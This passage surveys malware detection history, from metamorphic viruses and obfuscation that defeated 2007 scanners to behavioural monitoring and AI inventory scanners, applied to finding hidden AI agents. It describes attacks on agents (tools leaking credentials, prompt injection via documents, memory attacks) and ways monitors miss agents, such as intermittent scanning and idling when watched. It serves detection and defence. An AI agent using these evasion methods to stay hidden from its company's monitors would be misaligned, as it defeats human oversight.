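Early examples made only limited changes to their code. Regswap, from 1998, used the same instructions in every copy but stored its working values in different registers, the processor's small internal storage slots. A wildcard signature could still match it. Ghost rearranged its ten subroutines, which gives 3,628,800 possible versions, but scanners could find them with ordinary signatures for the same reason they could find Bad Boy.

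The Zperm family, from 2000, was harder to detect. Its viruses added and removed instructions each time they copied themselves, and never restored an original version, even in memory. An emulator therefore had no point at which it could stop and compare the virus with a stored signature.

In 2000 Chess and White presented their undetectable virus at an antivirus conference. Early the next year, a Russian virus writer called Zombie published a magazine with an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology". His Zmist virus took a program apart, inserted itself among the program's instructions and put everything back together. Ször and Ferrie, who considered it one of the most complex viruses ever written, explained how to detect it.

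Their paper describes several methods, each based on something the virus writer had not changed. The virus Puron inserted useless instructions between the real ones but kept the real ones in the same order, so a scanner could separate the code into individual instructions, ignore the useless ones and check the order of the rest. ACG, an older metamorphic virus, changed its instructions more thoroughly but still made the same requests to the operating system with the same values, and an emulator could watch for those requests. The encrypted form of Zmist made a program's data area at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk, which a scanner could check without reading any code.

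These methods were laborious and not always reliable. Programs that compress themselves can show the same difference in size as Zmist, so that check produced false positives. Most antivirus products missed ACG from time to time, although testers used it regularly. Ször and Ferrie concluded that perfect detection needed a routine that reduced any copy of a virus to its essential instructions, and someone had to write a separate routine for each virus.

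Few metamorphic viruses caused much trouble. Beaucamps considered them a serious future threat, but noted that they were still rare in 2007 and that many had bugs that made them easy to find and stop. Rewriting a program automatically without breaking it is difficult. Language models have since made it much easier to rewrite code, so anyone looking for AI agents can rely less on that difficulty.

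### Searching for meaning instead of bytes

By the early 2000s, academic researchers were asking whether a scanner could ignore the form of code and examine what it would do. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) first tested how much existing scanners depended on form. They altered known viruses in simple ways that did not affect what the viruses did, and all three commercial scanners they tested failed to detect the altered versions.

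Their conference slides, *Static Analysis of Binaries for Malicious Code Detection* (2003), list the four viruses: Chernobyl, f0sf0r0, Hare and z0mbie-6.b. The commercial tools detected none of the altered versions. Four viruses are too few to give a general error rate. Still, it is striking that such simple changes evaded the tools, since antivirus companies had by then been dealing with polymorphic viruses for more than ten years.

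Their own prototype, SAFE, first mapped the possible paths through a program, called a control flow graph, and labelled the instructions by what they did. It then looked for a path that matched a general description of malicious code. Adding instructions with no effect or using different registers did not prevent a match. SAFE resisted the common kinds of obfuscation, but it was very slow. Lomas, in a critical presentation of *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, pointed out that it took about 16 minutes to scan a harmless one-megabyte program. Making the labelled map took more than 13 of those minutes.

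Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues wrote in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005) that the basic fault of commercial scanners was that they relied on syntax, the form of the instructions, and ignored meaning. Their detector used templates of behaviour. One template described a program that decrypts itself, in which a loop reads data from one area of memory and writes to another, and the program then jumps to the area it has just written. This template fits both Cascade and anything the Mutation Engine produced, without specifying any of their bytes.

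*Testing malware detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) also turned its experiment into a general method for testing scanners. A tester takes a program that the scanner recognises, changes its form while keeping its behaviour, and checks whether the scanner still recognises it. The same test would suit a scanner that looks for AI agents. If the scanner finds an agent that names its model directly but misses it when a developer moves the name into another file, its score on openly declared agents will not predict its score on wrapped ones.

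### Three worms and five detectors

Detectors that analysed the meaning of code had done well on existing malware, but nobody had properly tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) reported such a test, using one version of the worm Klez and two of MyDoom (worms are programs that spread by themselves over a network). The test covered four commercial scanners (McAfee, Kaspersky, AntiVir and Ikarus) and a research tool that other academics had built to recognise worms of this kind.

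The research tool used model checking, which searches the possible paths through a program for one that fits a logical description. To detect worms, it looked for a path on which the program gets the name of its own file from Windows and then passes that name to the function that copies files, thereby copying itself. This description fits many worms, including ones the tool's makers had never seen.

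All five detectors recognised the original worms. Moser and colleagues then obfuscated the worms, checked that they still worked, and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Worms found before | Worms found after |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 3 | 2 |
| AntiVir | 3 | 2 |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 0 |
| Ikarus | 3 | 0 |
| Model checker | 3 | 0 |

The obfuscation hid the fixed numbers that determine where a program jumps next, which function it calls or where it finds a piece of data. A static analyser reads these numbers in the code to map the program. Moser and colleagues replaced them with calculations that always gave the right number when the program ran, but whose result an analyser could not work out by reading the code.

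Such calculations are hard to analyse because the analyser has to allow for everything the program might encounter when it runs. Each yes-or-no choice in the code can double the number of cases, so thirty choices can produce more than a billion. To finish in a reasonable time, analysers usually treat the exact value as unknown. If that value selects one of 500 functions, the analysis can only show that the program may call any of them. This problem doesn't arise when the program runs, because it follows one path and gets one value.

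An ordinary AI application creates the same gap when it reads its model's address from a settings file, but the company can give the scanner that file. Moser and colleagues designed their calculations to withstand analysis even when the analyser had the entire program. For one version, they showed that finding the exact value is as hard as solving the kind of logic puzzle that Bueno and colleagues used in their proof about packers.

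A static analyser can use a description of behaviour only if it can match the description to the code, and hidden values repeatedly prevented the model checker from doing this. The tool relied on another program to translate the worm's machine code into readable instructions, and that program could not determine which instruction would run next. When the researchers turned off the part of the obfuscation that caused this, the translation was correct again, but the tool could no longer identify which Windows functions the worm called. Even with that information, it could not have confirmed that the file name in the first call was the one used in the second.

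An emulator that ran a program until known code appeared would not have helped much either, because the obfuscated worms ran in their new form and never restored their old code.

The disguise was also fairly practical. It worked on finished programs without their source code, and only 11 of 774 ordinary Linux programs crashed after being disguised the same way. The code more than tripled in size on average, and programs that did heavy calculations took about 50% longer to run. Neither drawback is likely to discourage a worm's author, because the worm runs on other people's computers.

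The experiment used only three worms, and Moser and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found malware in circulation that used these techniques. Their results show what a capable attacker could do against the detectors of 2007, but do not measure how often those detectors failed for ordinary users.

### Leftover data

McAfee's and AntiVir's scanners still caught two of the three worms because the obfuscation tool had rewritten the worms' instructions but not their data sections. A program's data section holds material such as text and fixed tables. Moser and colleagues investigated the surprising result and found that McAfee's signature for the two worms was based on bytes in the data section. AntiVir's scanner used signatures for both code and data.

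Leftover data of this kind often reveals a program whose code is well hidden. Finding every recognisable piece of text or data is a separate task from rewriting instructions automatically, and it is easy to overlook. AI agents tend to contain a lot of such data, and prompts and API keys have since helped analysts find malware that uses language models.

These traces are also easy to remove once someone knows about them. McAfee's scanner missed even the original worms after the researchers overwrote the bytes it was looking for. Changing any one of a few bytes hid the obfuscated versions from AntiVir. Moser and colleagues added that malware can encrypt its data with a different key in each copy, much as Cascade did with its code in 1988.

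### Obfuscation as a warning sign

Disguised code often looks odd. The worms in Moser and colleagues' experiment contained many instructions for returning from a function but none for calling one, a combination that ordinary software doesn't have. A scanner could flag such a program as suspicious without analyzing what it does.

Honest developers also disguise code, mainly to stop competitors from copying it. Others compress their programs to save space, which can also hide the code from a scanner. *Virus Bulletin* warned in 1992 that people were distributing viruses inside files compressed with common tools such as PKLITE and LZEXE, where many scanners could not detect them. Many people used those tools legitimately, so flagging every compressed file would have caused constant false alarms.

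At the Black Hat security conference in 2006, AV-TEST, a German firm that tests antivirus products, reported that nearly all of them gave false positives on packed files. Some products marked many packed files as "suspicious". Others misidentified harmless packed files as specific malware, and AV-TEST thought bad signatures might be the cause.

The warning is less useful when obfuscation is common among harmless programs. Suppose 200 of a company's 5,000 repositories contain obfuscated code, and two of those 200 hide an unapproved AI agent. A rule that flags all obfuscated code would be wrong 198 times out of 200. It would still reduce the number of repositories that need a closer look from 5,000 to 200, and a reviewer could ask the developers of each one for the original source. Obfuscation is a good reason to investigate a program, but a company that blocked every flagged program would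 mostly block its own legitimate software.

Moser and colleagues saw more promise in running the code. Most obfuscation stops working once a program runs, because a disguised worm still has to call Windows to copy its file, and a tool can record that call without tracing how the program reached it. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware, and that dynamic analysis was a necessary addition.

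## Detecting programs by what they do, 1996 onward

Eleven years before Moser and colleagues recommended watching programs run, a group at the University of New Mexico built a detector that did so. The idea came from the immune system, which learns to recognise the body's own cells and treats other things as suspect. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed recognising a program by the order of its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. The method learned what a program normally did and measured how far a new run differed, so it needed no list of known attacks.

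### Learning what is normal

The first stage is to record a program's system calls during normal use. For each call, the method notes which calls come one, two and three places later. The paper's example is a run of eight calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

It doesn't matter here what the calls do, because the method looks only at their order. The run produces this table of normal pairs:

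| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

The second stage compares a new run with the table. Suppose the fourth call is now `open` instead of `mmap`:

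`open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Four pairs in this run are not in the table. The first `open` is followed by another `open` three places later, `read` by an `open` two places later, and the new `open` by an `open` one place later and a `getrlimit` two places later. The run's eight calls contain 18 pairs (seven neighbours, six pairs two places apart and five pairs three places apart), so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

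Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages of different kinds, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs when they compared calls up to five places apart. Nearly all the pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. They then compared other runs with this profile:

| Run | Mismatches with normal sendmail |
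|---|---|
| A web server | 4.8% |
| A file-transfer program | 31.5% |
| An attack through sendmail's error log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| An attack through an old mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mail accounts forwarding to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

The forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, scored six times as high as the successful "decode" attack. The score measures how unfamiliar a run is, which is only a rough guide to how harmful it is. Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, since the programs would behave normally.

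The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for new, ordinary email, because Forrest and colleagues kept adding patterns to the profile until their test messages produced no mismatches. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, later measured a false-alarm rate on a working name server, a machine that looks up internet addresses. After 21 days of training, the 1996 method produced about one false alarm every four days. A later version, which stored whole six-call sequences instead of pairs, produced about nine a day. Storing pairs leads to fewer false alarms because the pairs can combine into sequences that never occurred in training. They allowed about 9.4 million different six-call sequences, while the later version allowed only the 958 that occurred in training. The additional sequences also give an attacker more ways to look normal.

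### Sandboxes and endpoint monitors

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, in which an analyst runs a suspicious program and records what it does. The record usually includes the files the program reads and changes, the other programs it starts and the addresses it tries to contact. A sandbox can reveal harmful behaviour in code nobody has seen before, whereas the emulators in virus scanners ran programs mainly to expose known code.

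King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, used a similar setup to study attacks on AI agents. They ran each session in a new container, an isolated environment they discarded afterwards, and recorded about 3,500 events per session, such as process starts, file access and network traffic. They also kept a transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls. They then measured how well detectors distinguished attacks from ordinary sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

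In one attack, a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file. Detectors that used only the transcript averaged 0.59, because the copying never appeared there, while those that used only system calls averaged 0.98. System calls were less useful when the attack was misleading text in a document the agent looked up. On that attack, detectors scored 0.91 with the transcript and 0.70 with system calls.

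Endpoint monitoring runs on laptops and servers in everyday use. The main products, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), record which program started which, as well as the commands each one ran, the files and settings it changed and the connections it opened. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives two examples of behaviour that such products have long treated as suspicious: a document editor that starts a command shell, and a program that injects code into another. An endpoint monitor can follow a program for months as it works with real data and accounts, but the program may do harm before anyone responds to an alarm.

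### Where behaviour can mislead

Like any test run, a sandbox test can miss an AI feature that starts only in certain cases, such as when a customer asks for a refund. The best solution is to monitor the program in real use, since a feature that never runs there can't do any harm. But some monitors check only at intervals. Canale and Soulis built a simple agent that called a model service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Their detector scanned the machine 40 times at random intervals and found the agent 15 times. At that rate, five independent scans would all miss it about one time in ten. An hourly scan will nearly always miss a script that runs for five seconds.

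Malware can also look for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if it finds them. Analysts respond by making the sandbox more like an ordinary machine, or by monitoring the real machine. A hidden agent that stays idle whenever it is monitored may go undetected, but permanent monitoring at least limits what it can do.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed that a sophisticated attacker can disguise an intrusion well enough to get past a published behavioural detector. Comparing longer sequences of calls makes such disguises harder, but Inoue and Somayaji found that it also causes more false alarms. On their name server, the 1996 method raised one false alarm every four days with six-call sequences and about seven a day with 32-call sequences. Detectors can also check details that the 1996 method ignored, such as which file a program opens.

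Normal behaviour also changes over time, because people update software and change how they work. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that they had not allowed for this. A detector can keep learning, but Axelsson (2000) warns in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker could then train it to treat an attack as normal.

A detector may also learn the habits of one product and treat them as normal behaviour in general. King and colleagues trained their detectors on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then tested four of them on a simpler agent program that used a different model. Three still worked fairly well, but the fourth scored only 0.66. It relied on the number of temporary files, and Claude Code always uses some, but the simpler program often used none.

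### Rare agents and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 services, 100 of which are hidden AI agents, and a behavioural detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other services. It raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. If there are only 10 hidden agents, it raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones.

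In general, let *p* be the share of services that are hidden agents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows what happens when the company improves one rate and leaves the other unchanged.

| Share of alarms that are correct | 100 hidden agents | 10 hidden agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 31% | 4% |
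| Detection rate raised to 100% | 34% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

Catching every agent makes almost no difference to how far the company can trust an alarm. Cutting false alarms makes a very large one.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only one harmless entry in 100,000. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, and he wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times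 too high. The best signature-based detector came close to his target, but signature-based detectors did much worse on previously unseen attacks.

The problem is less serious for a one-off inventory. The company in the example could investigate all 288 alarms and find 90 agents, whereas checking 288 services at random would find about three. It could also record which services were harmless, so nobody would have to check them again. With continuous monitoring, new false alarms keep arriving, and staff may start to ignore them.

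A second test can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the company ran a second test with the same error rates on the 288 flagged services, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 81 true alarms and 4 false ones would remain. But two behavioural tests may well be wrong about the same programs, which is one reason to combine behavioural tests with signatures.

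### Signatures and behaviour together

Behavioural detection supplemented signatures rather than replacing them. Axelsson cites proposals from 1988 to combine the two, and Forrest and colleagues wrote in 1996 that many detection systems already did. EDR products still use both. Canale and Soulis describe how these products look for suspicious behaviour and can also inventory installed software using signatures such as product names and installation records.

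Analysts can use a signature to identify a program, even when it isn't running. They can detect a program with no known signature by its behaviour, but that may not be enough to identify it. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with "behavioural twins", two programs that run the same commands with the same timing but contact different services. One is an agent that contacts a language model, and the other is an ordinary script that contacts, for example, a catalogue of Python packages. A detector that ignores which service a program contacts can't tell them apart.

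The test used a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins of agents. The first behavioural rule flagged any script interpreter or similar host program that had an encrypted connection and ran a command shell. The second rule applied the same conditions to every program. The combined detector also checked for known AI services, settings and tools.

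| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| First behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Second behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Combined detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged a routine installation of a JavaScript package as well as the three twins. The combined detector's perfect score overstates its performance, because Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after earlier runs of the same test, and the detector found two of the agents in only three of five runs. The signature detector found nothing because all the test agents were home-made scripts. Signatures were more useful for the commercial tools on the same computer, including the coding agent OpenCode, which was installed but not active.

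Signatures can go out of date too. An earlier version of the combined detector reported traces of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which was not installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder.

### What counts as abnormal for an AI agent

Forrest and colleagues were optimistic about their method because most programs have fixed code and make system calls at fixed places in it. An agent's own code may be fixed too, but its next action depends on the model's output. The same agent might repair a program and later compare hotel prices.

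*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested a descendant of the 1996 method on an agent that did coding, research, system administration and general office tasks. The detector learned from 176 normal runs, then had to distinguish 60 new normal runs from 55 attacks on the agent's memory, instructions or settings. It flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of the 60 normal runs, so its alarms did little to separate attacks from normal runs.

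This detector stored whole sequences, like the version that had caused more false alarms on Inoue and Somayaji's name server, so the original pairs might have done better. But other kinds of detector also performed poorly. Falco, a widely used monitor with written rules, caught 43 of the attacks and flagged 21 of the normal runs. One of the most selective detectors flagged only three normal runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector with a similar problem, which was trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity and flagged 66.7% of harmless ones.

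King and colleagues had better results, probably because most of their detectors learned from examples of attacks as well as normal sessions. Using system calls alone, these detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on types of attack they had not been trained on, while Falco's standard rules scored 0.57. Even so, the system calls in a typical attack looked much like those in a typical normal session, and the detectors could tell the two apart only in the more extreme sessions.

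"Abnormal" can also mean unsuitable for the task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detectors that look for unusual signals in a run from those that judge an agent's conduct against its goals and safety requirements, often using another language model. An agent that sends its first email is doing nothing wrong if the user has just asked for one. Opening the payroll file is a problem when the task is to translate a menu, even if the agent opens that file every month.

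Such judgements are easier for an agent with a narrow job. *TraceAegis* (2025) divides an agent's work into stable steps and checks whether each meets set conditions. In tests that included a clinic triage agent and a purchasing task, it did better than general-purpose language models acting as judges. However, someone has to prepare labelled examples for each job, and *TrajAD* (2026) notes a lack of data contrasting normal and abnormal agent runs.

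Hidden agents pose a more basic difficulty, because the company may not know that an agent is present, let alone what its task is. A monitor can still compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If an invoicing program has made the same few kinds of request for two years and then starts running shell commands, the change is suspicious even if the new behaviour would be normal for an agent. In the 1996 experiment, all the other programs differed from sendmail more than any of the attacks on sendmail did, which suggests this kind of monitoring may be better at detecting a new agent than at assessing an existing one's behaviour. The comparison works only if the company recorded the service's normal behaviour before the agent arrived, and an ordinary software update could set off the same alarm.

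## Scanners that list the AI in source code, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several companies and research groups offered scanners that read a repository and list the AI in it. Unlike comparing a service with its own past, scanning source code requires neither a running program nor records from before the agent arrived.

Most of these scanners write the list as an AI bill of materials. It is modeled on the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that a 2021 US executive order made compulsory for software sold to federal agencies. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes how the two main standards for such inventories added fields for AI models and data, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

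These standards define the format of an entry, but whether an agent gets one depends on how the scanner searches. Some scanners match words, some work out which library function each call refers to, and some build a graph of each agent and its parts. Most public information about the commercial products comes from their makers, whose documentation describes features far more often than error rates. Wang and colleagues published an academic comparison of four tools, but they built one of them.

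### Matching words and imports

Trusera's scanner searches files with regular expressions, which are text patterns such as `sk-ant-` followed by letters and digits. Trusera chose this method because it is fast and works across programming languages. Trusera says the scanner recognises more than 25 AI libraries in seven languages. An optional "deep" mode also parses Python code.

Keyword matching can find AI that more careful methods overlook, because it counts a model name wherever it appears, whether in code or in a settings file. For the same reason, it also counts model names in files that nobody uses any more.

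*AIROM* (2026), the documentation of an open-source scanner, describes a partial remedy, which is to give every entry a confidence score. Twelve matches of the same pattern raise the score only slightly above that of a single match. Matches by different methods raise it more. If one method alone would give a confidence of *p* and another *q*, the combined score is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.85, for example, combine to 0.985. The formula assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is often doubtful. An abandoned experiment can leave the same library in both the dependency list and an import, so both matches mislead for the same reason. The score reflects how much evidence the scanner has, but measuring how often a score of 0.985 is right requires a test on labelled code.

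### Working out what a call refers to

Python lets a programmer rename a library function when importing it:

```
from anthropic import Anthropic as Client
helper = Client()
```

A scanner that resolves names traces `Client` back to `anthropic.Anthropic` and looks up that full name in a catalogue of AI libraries. It also ignores an unrelated class named `Anthropic` in the company's own code.

SafeDep's scanner, vet, works this way and lists calls rather than imports. It ignores libraries that a file imports but never calls, which avoids the false positives that abandoned imports cause in simpler scanners. The catalogue limits what an entry can show, though. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese model providers, tell developers to reach their models through OpenAI's library, and vet lists those calls as OpenAI. The inventory then correctly shows that the program uses AI but names the wrong supplier,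 which matters to a company that has approved only certain suppliers.

It is less clear how vet handles a program that contacts a model by a plain web request. SafeDep's guide says such requests appear in the results, but its example is a call to Anthropic's own library.

Cisco's AI BOM also resolves names and checks them against a catalogue. In addition, it looks at what the code passes to an agent, so it can record that the agent uses a particular tool. An earlier version of the documentation described a language model as an optional extra for extracting model names. The current release requires one for every scan. Fixed rules identify candidates, and the language model confirms or rejects each one and looks for components that the rules missed.

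Cisco, the vendor, claims that this step eliminates false positives. Users can test that claim on their own code with a command in the product that measures precision and recall against a file of correct answers. They also need to check that the language model was working, because Cisco warns that a slow model can time out and leave only the results of the fixed rules, with no obvious sign of the failure. An auditor comparing two inventories of the same repository would need to know whether the model was working for both.

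Cisco's scanner supports seven languages, but unevenly. In Python, its rules can detect when code creates an agent or connects to a tool server. In Java, Go or C#, they detect little more than imports and model names written directly in the code, so the scanner relies on the language model to find most of the rest.

AQtive Guard reports that its analyser, which traces a model's name backwards through several files, correctly identifies 85% of the language models used in the 1,000 top public repositories on GitHub. The company calls this an internal benchmark and doesn't explain how it counted the models that the analyser missed, which is the hard part of such a measurement. The figure also covers only models, so it doesn't show how many agents the analyser would find.

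### Linking an agent to its parts

An inventory that lists only components shows little about what an agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that it may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. To show that, the scanner has to connect each agent with its tools and permissions.

AgentFlow, the analyser that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, does this in three stages. It first looks for constructs, the pieces of code to which a framework gives a special meaning, such as a marker that turns an ordinary function into a tool. For each construct, it traces the names back to their definitions and records short facts. For the email program described earlier, these include "OpsAgent may call SendEmail" and "ResearchAgent may hand over to OpsAgent". It then joins the facts about each agent. The path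 from OpsAgent to SendEmail runs through the approval rule because the tool requires approval. Finally, it adds the connections between agents, including indirect ones where one agent writes to a shared memory that another reads.

AgentFlow then produces an inventory with a simple query on the finished graph. For each agent, the inventory lists every connected prompt, model, tool, memory and other agent.

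The first stage depends on rules that someone has to write for each framework. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks and ran the tool on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub.

| Framework | Constructs with a rule | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3,823 |
| CrewAI | 15 | 947 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 442 |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 146 |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 41 |
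| Total | 143 | 5,399 |

The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per project, and 95% of projects took less than about three minutes, so it is practical for a company with thousands of repositories. The rules need regular updating because the frameworks change quickly. They do not cover other programming languages, finished products such as Claude Code, or agents built in visual tools without writing code.

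### Why 784 agents is not a detection rate

Wang and colleagues also ran AgentFlow and three other inventory tools on the same 100 projects, 20 for each framework.

| Tool | Agents | Models | Prompts | Tools | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 784 | 260 | 434 | 565 | 2,295 |
| Drako | 141 | 201 | 275 | 194 | 971 |
| Cisco | 17 | 90 | 0 | 4 | 141 |
| Trusera | 0 | 236 | 0 | 0 | 3,615 |

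AgentFlow listed more than five times as many agents as Drako, but the table doesn't show how many of the listed agents are real or how many each tool missed. Recall is the share of the real agents that a tool finds, so calculating it requires knowing how many agents the 100 projects really contain. AgentFlow's 784 entries would give a recall of 97.5% if 780 were correct and the projects contained 800 agents, but 50% if only 500 were correct and the projects contained 1,000. Two of the researchers inspected AgentFlow's inventories for mistakes, but the paper reports neither precision nor recall for them.

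Another result in the paper shows how hard the counts are to interpret. In a separate test on the 60 projects that use LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI or OpenAI Agents SDK, AgentFlow listed 738 agents, about 12 per project. If it counted the same way in both tests, the other 40 projects, which use LlamaIndex or Semantic Kernel, added only 46 agents, about one each. Those projects may contain few agents, since many developers use LlamaIndex just to search documents. AgentFlow may also recognise agents less well in those frameworks, or a few very large projects may account for most of the 738.

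The tools are also designed to list different things. In this comparison, Trusera's scanner produced the longest list of the four, but it listed mostly models and software packages and named no agents, although Trusera promises in its documentation to "Discover every AI agent". Each of the 100 projects imports an agent framework, so a tool that reports imports might have been enough for a reviewer who only wanted to know which repositories contain AI. The reviewer would have learned much less about what the agents could do. AgentFlow recorded 1,008 links between components, while Cisco's tool recorded 22 and Trusera's none.

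Some tools also failed to finish. In the test on 60 projects, the scanner Agentic Radar failed on 29 and listed 149 agents in the other 31. A company that adds up such results without recording the failures would count 29 unexamined projects as free of agents.

### Sample code in the inventory

A long list can also consist mostly of irrelevant entries. When AIROM's developers ran the scanner on its own repository, it reported 185 components, but 180 of them were test fixtures, sample files used only to check whether the scanner recognises them. According to the AIROM documentation, an uncorrected inventory would list fifty models as dependencies of a program that calls none.

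A scanner's repository is an extreme case because it is full of deliberate examples. But tests in many ordinary projects also mention a model or imitate its replies, and tutorials and demonstrations can cause the same problem.

AIROM addresses this by checking where the evidence is. If a component appears only in test files, the scanner records it but leaves it out of the table users normally see. If at least one ordinary file also uses the component, it stays in the table. The scanner recognises test files by exact conventions, such as a folder named `tests`, because a looser rule would hide real code. SafeDep's guide suggests excluding test files with the pattern `.*test.*`, which matches any path containing "test" and would also exclude files named `latest.py` or `testimonials.py`.

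Hiding test code can hide real agents even when the rule works correctly. Developers often run tests automatically on a company server, and a test may start a real agent with a real API key. Someone who only wants to know which AI a product contains can ignore that agent, but someone who wants to know where agents run inside the company would have to switch the test files back on.

False positives are much rarer when the scanner looks for something with a fixed form. *AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of files that developers write for coding agents, reports 99.87% precision for its configuration file search, based on 806 sampled detections. Claude agents labelled the sample by comparing the files with the vendors' documentation. Coding tools look for these files under particular names and in particular places, so few other files can be mistaken for them.

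### The audit of AgentFlow's warnings

Wang and colleagues published error rates for a different use of AgentFlow, finding security risks. AgentFlow warns when text from a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. For instance, someone might hide an instruction in a document so that the agent emails a file to a stranger. AgentFlow found this kind of risk in 238 of the 5,399 projects (4.4%). The agents could send data outside the program in 129 of the projects, work with files in 74, query a database in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some projects appear in more than one group.

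Two of the researchers checked 100 of the warnings by reading the source code and found that 73 were real risks. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow found a real path from the prompt to the tool but treated the tool as more dangerous than it was. The tool might only read files or do calculations. The graph was therefore right in at least 98 of the 100 cases.

The nine missed risks came from a sample of 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no warning. They stemmed mainly from custom wrappers, dynamically attached tools and unusual orchestration code. The true share of such agents with a missed risk could plausibly be between about 5% and 16%.

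The 9% is the share of agents without a warning that are risky, so AgentFlow's recall, the share of all risky agents that it warns about, isn't necessarily 91%. Suppose 1,000 agents have sensitive tools, AgentFlow correctly warns about 100 of them, and 9% of the other 900 are also risky. It has then found 100 risky agents and missed 81, so its recall is only 55%. If it correctly warns about 500 and 9% of the other 500 are risky, its recall is 92%.

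### Agents that the search could not include

All these results come from projects that were easy to identify. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that import any of the five frameworks, then removed those in which AgentFlow recognised no framework constructs. This method would normally miss a project whose agent contacts its model by a plain web request or uses only a company's private wrapper. The study can show how well AgentFlow analyses agents that import one of these frameworks, but not how many other agents exist or what share of them a scanner would miss.

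This was a sensible way to build a large collection, and the paper states its scope clearly, but applying the results to a company's own code is a problem. Public GitHub projects include many experiments and examples that use a framework as its documentation suggests. A large company's private code probably contains more in-house wrappers, which were among the main causes of error even in the public sample.

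Measuring what a scanner misses requires checking repositories in which it found nothing. *AgentTorrent* sampled 200 of the 29,955 repositories in which its search had found no configuration files, checked their file lists, and found one repository with a file that the search had missed. If that rate holds for all 29,955, the search missed files in about 150 of them, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 833.

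A company could do the same with an agent scanner by picking 200 repositories with a clean result and asking experienced developers to read them. This would take much longer, because nobody can recognise a wrapped agent from a list of file names. Even if the developers found no agents, up to about 1.5% of the clean repositories could still contain one, or up to 75 in a company with 5,000 clean repositories.

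### Calls that the code does not name

Many scanners rely on a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. SafeDep's and Cisco's tools both build one. To do this, a scanner has to work out the target of each call, and some common programming techniques make that difficult.

With reflection, a program stores the name of a class or function as text and looks it up while running. The command `eval` runs text as code, so if the text comes from a database, the scanner can't find that code in the files. A plug-in system searches a folder or list for extra modules and loads whatever it finds. Chen and Li (2026) stress in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* that loading a Python module runs code in it. Plug-in managers can load modules automatically, so an agent in a plug-in can start even if the main program never mentions it.

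Analysers sometimes fail even when the name is in plain view. *Typify* (2026), which presents a tool for working out what kind of value each Python variable holds, gives this example:

```
module_name = "os.path"
mod = importlib.import_module(module_name)
```

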